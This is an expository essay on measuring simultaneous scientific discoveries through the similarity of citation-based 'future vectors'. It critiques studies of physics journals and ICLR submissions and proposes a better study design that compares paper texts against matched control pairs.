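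In the University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption*, Kim said the two measures differed most on papers that turned out to be famous simultaneous discoveries. These papers also had very similar future vectors, so the group began searching for other pairs like them.

The future vector summarizes what later papers draw on, not what they find. Two versions can have similar future vectors even if no paper cites both, as long as their descendants build on the same literature. The vector can therefore reveal two separate sets of readers doing much the same work, which counting shared citations would miss.

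### The search in physics

The group searched the journals of the American Physical Society, about 644,000 papers, for pairs from the same year with very similar future vectors. The search found 18,417 possible pairs, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists find a new way to detect scientific breakthroughs*. The group then checked 80 highly cited papers by hand and judged that 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 of those were independent. The other 30 came from authors who had spread related findings over several papers. The method's success rate is therefore 80% for finding papers that share a discovery, but 43% for finding independent discoveries.

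The web page's list of the eleven papers on which the measures disagreed most is also loose about what counts as the same result. It includes real twins, such as the 1970 papers by David Baltimore and by Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani on an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. But it also pairs Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on the behaviour of electrons with a 1964 paper that Kohn co-wrote, and Steven Weinberg's 1967 paper on the electromagnetic and weak forces with one that Sheldon Glashow published six years earlier. Papers with similar futures seem to be ones that physicists use together, whether or not separate groups reached the same result at about the same time.

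### The search at a machine learning conference

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the method to 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The citation map included only links between ICLR submissions, and 22,302 papers had enough links to get both vectors. Huang looked for pairs of papers from the same year that shared no authors and whose future vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, then applied further filters.

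| Requirement added | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| same year, similarity of at least 0.9 | 483,809 |
| no shared authors | 482,850 |
| at least three citations each from other ICLR submissions | 334 |
| both papers belong to an identifiable topic | 162 |
| both belong to the same topic | 4 |

Nearly all the candidates disappeared when Huang required three citations each, because the vectors of rarely cited papers are based on very little information. One pair with a similarity of 0.999 consisted of a paper on networks with taxonomies and another on least-squares regression.

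Huang tested the remaining 162 pairs by two criteria. Neither paper could cite the other, and at least 20% of the papers citing the less-cited one had to cite both. 115 pairs passed. But the second criterion is not an independent check, because shared citing papers also help make future vectors similar. For example, the pair that Huang describes as the first confirmed simultaneous discovery at ICLR passed, but judging by their titles, the two papers hardly report the same result. Both concern robots that handle objects, but one is about learning which lengths matter when a robot fits objects into spaces, and the other presents a benchmark for the safe use of robot hands.

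The rule against direct citations is meant to ensure independence, but it also excludes real twins. It would exclude the flow matching, rectified flow and stochastic interpolant papers, which all appeared at ICLR in 2023, because their final versions cite the competing papers as concurrent work.

Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics and suggests three possible reasons:

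- Preprints circulate well before conference deadlines, so a second group often cites the first, and what would have been a parallel discovery in a journal-based field looks like a sequence.
- Research topics change so fast that nine years cover three to five generations of them. One version may already have become the standard reference before both reach a conference.
- Papers often look alike because they target the same benchmark. They have converged on a shared predecessor rather than discovered something independently.

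The first reason is plausible, but it partly explains why twins are hard to detect rather than why they are rare. Preprints didn't prevent the three flow papers from coming out within weeks of one another, but did give the authors time to add citations before the conference.

The comparison with physics is also weak. Before filtering, Huang had about 22 candidate pairs per paper with vectors, while Kim's group had about 0.03 per paper in its collection. After requiring an identifiable topic, Huang had 0.007. AI therefore looks far richer or far poorer in simultaneous discoveries than physics, depending on how much filtering is applied. Kim's group also judged its cases by reading them and included cases with shared authors, which Huang excluded.

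The vectors also depend on how the researcher trains them. Huang found that disruption scores from two versions of the training procedure were slightly negatively correlated, and attributed this mainly to the order in which the model received the chains. With a fixed procedure and different random seeds, the correlation was about 0.55. If the similarities between papers are equally unstable, another run could produce a rather different list of pairs.

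### Why similar futures cannot settle the question

The searches selected pairs because their futures were similar, so the results can't show how often independent versions have the same descendants. Suppose a field has 200 pairs of twins, of which 120 have similar futures and 80 do not. The search can find at most the 120, and every pair it finds will have similar futures. Every pair it finds would also have similar futures if only 20 of the 200 did.

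The earlier citation example shows how a pair drops out. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the 50 papers citing both versions draw on one literature, the 50 citing only the first draw on a second, and the 30 citing only the second draw on a third. If three perpendicular vectors of length one represent these literatures, the averages are:

- first version: (0.5, 0.5, 0)
- second version: (0.625, 0, 0.375)

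Their cosine similarity is 0.61, well below Huang's threshold of 0.9, so the search would discard this pair. But a study of steering needs pairs like this one, with a large shared readership and two separate lines of follow-on research. Selecting twins by joint citation, as Bikard did, causes a similar problem.

Averaging can also hide differences among the remaining pairs. If half of one paper's descendants draw on statistics and half on biology, while all of the other paper's descendants combine the two, both averages point midway between the fields. The future vectors match, even though one version led to two specialized literatures and the other to a single mixed one.

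The famous cases are somewhat better evidence, because people knew they were simultaneous discoveries before anyone calculated their vectors. They show that some twins have very similar futures. But they became famous as twins partly because physicists credited both versions, often with a shared Nobel Prize, so they are probably more similar than most twins. The Brighter Side of News reports that the method may miss parallel discoveries in scholarly communities with little contact, where one would most expect the versions to lead to different work.

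### A better comparison

A sounder study would choose its twins without information about their descendants, for example by comparing the papers' content. *More of the same?* (2026) shows that this is feasible at scale. For each field and year, it compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the previous five years, and identified 614 pairs that express essentially the same scientific proposition. Each pair matches a paper with an earlier one, so a study of multiple discovery would have to repeat the search among papers released within a few months of each other.

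Text comparison could still miss twins that describe one result in different vocabularies, such as the statistical model that population geneticists and computer scientists both developed. Papers often describe a competitor as "concurrent" or "independent" work, as the flow matching and Matryoshka papers did, so searching for such statements would catch some of these twins. The search fails when the groups never hear of each other, which is when text comparison is most useful, so it would be best to use both.

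The study would also need pairs of unrelated results for comparison, because papers on one topic share many descendants anyway. Shu and Pan (2023), in *The survival of scientific stylization*, used a simple version of this design to test a measure of how unusual a paper's text is. They used joint citations and shared references to find 10,641 pairs of biomedical twins, and compared each pair with a random paper from the same field and year. Scores differed by no more than 0.05 in 88% of the twin pairs and in fewer than 40% of the random pairs. They compared texts, but the same kind of control would work for descendants.

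However, a random paper from the same field is a rather easy comparison. A better one would be a paper that reports a different result but is on the same narrow topic as the twin, from a similar journal and with a similar number of citations. An overlap of 38% between twins is high if these matched pairs typically overlap by 5%, but if they overlap by 30%, most of the twins' overlap probably comes from the topic.

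Even when the overlap is high, the papers that cite only one version may differ. In the original example, 50 papers cite only the first version and 30 cite only the second. Readers who didn't know which version each paper cited could classify all 80 by topic, method and measure of success. Researchers could then split the 80 papers at random into groups of 50 and 30, thousands of times. If the real groups differ from each other more than the groups in nearly all the random splits, the two versions have different follow-on research. This would satisfy the difference test but not the counterfactual test, since people with different interests may have chosen different versions. Leaving out later work by the original teams would at least remove the most obvious common cause of both the citation and the research direction.

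ICLR would be a good place to try this, because it makes both accepted and rejected submissions public. Huang found that 71% of the 24,900 rejected submissions never reappeared as preprints or in any other indexed venue. Some of these may be twins of accepted papers, and comparing abstracts could find twins that a citation search could not.
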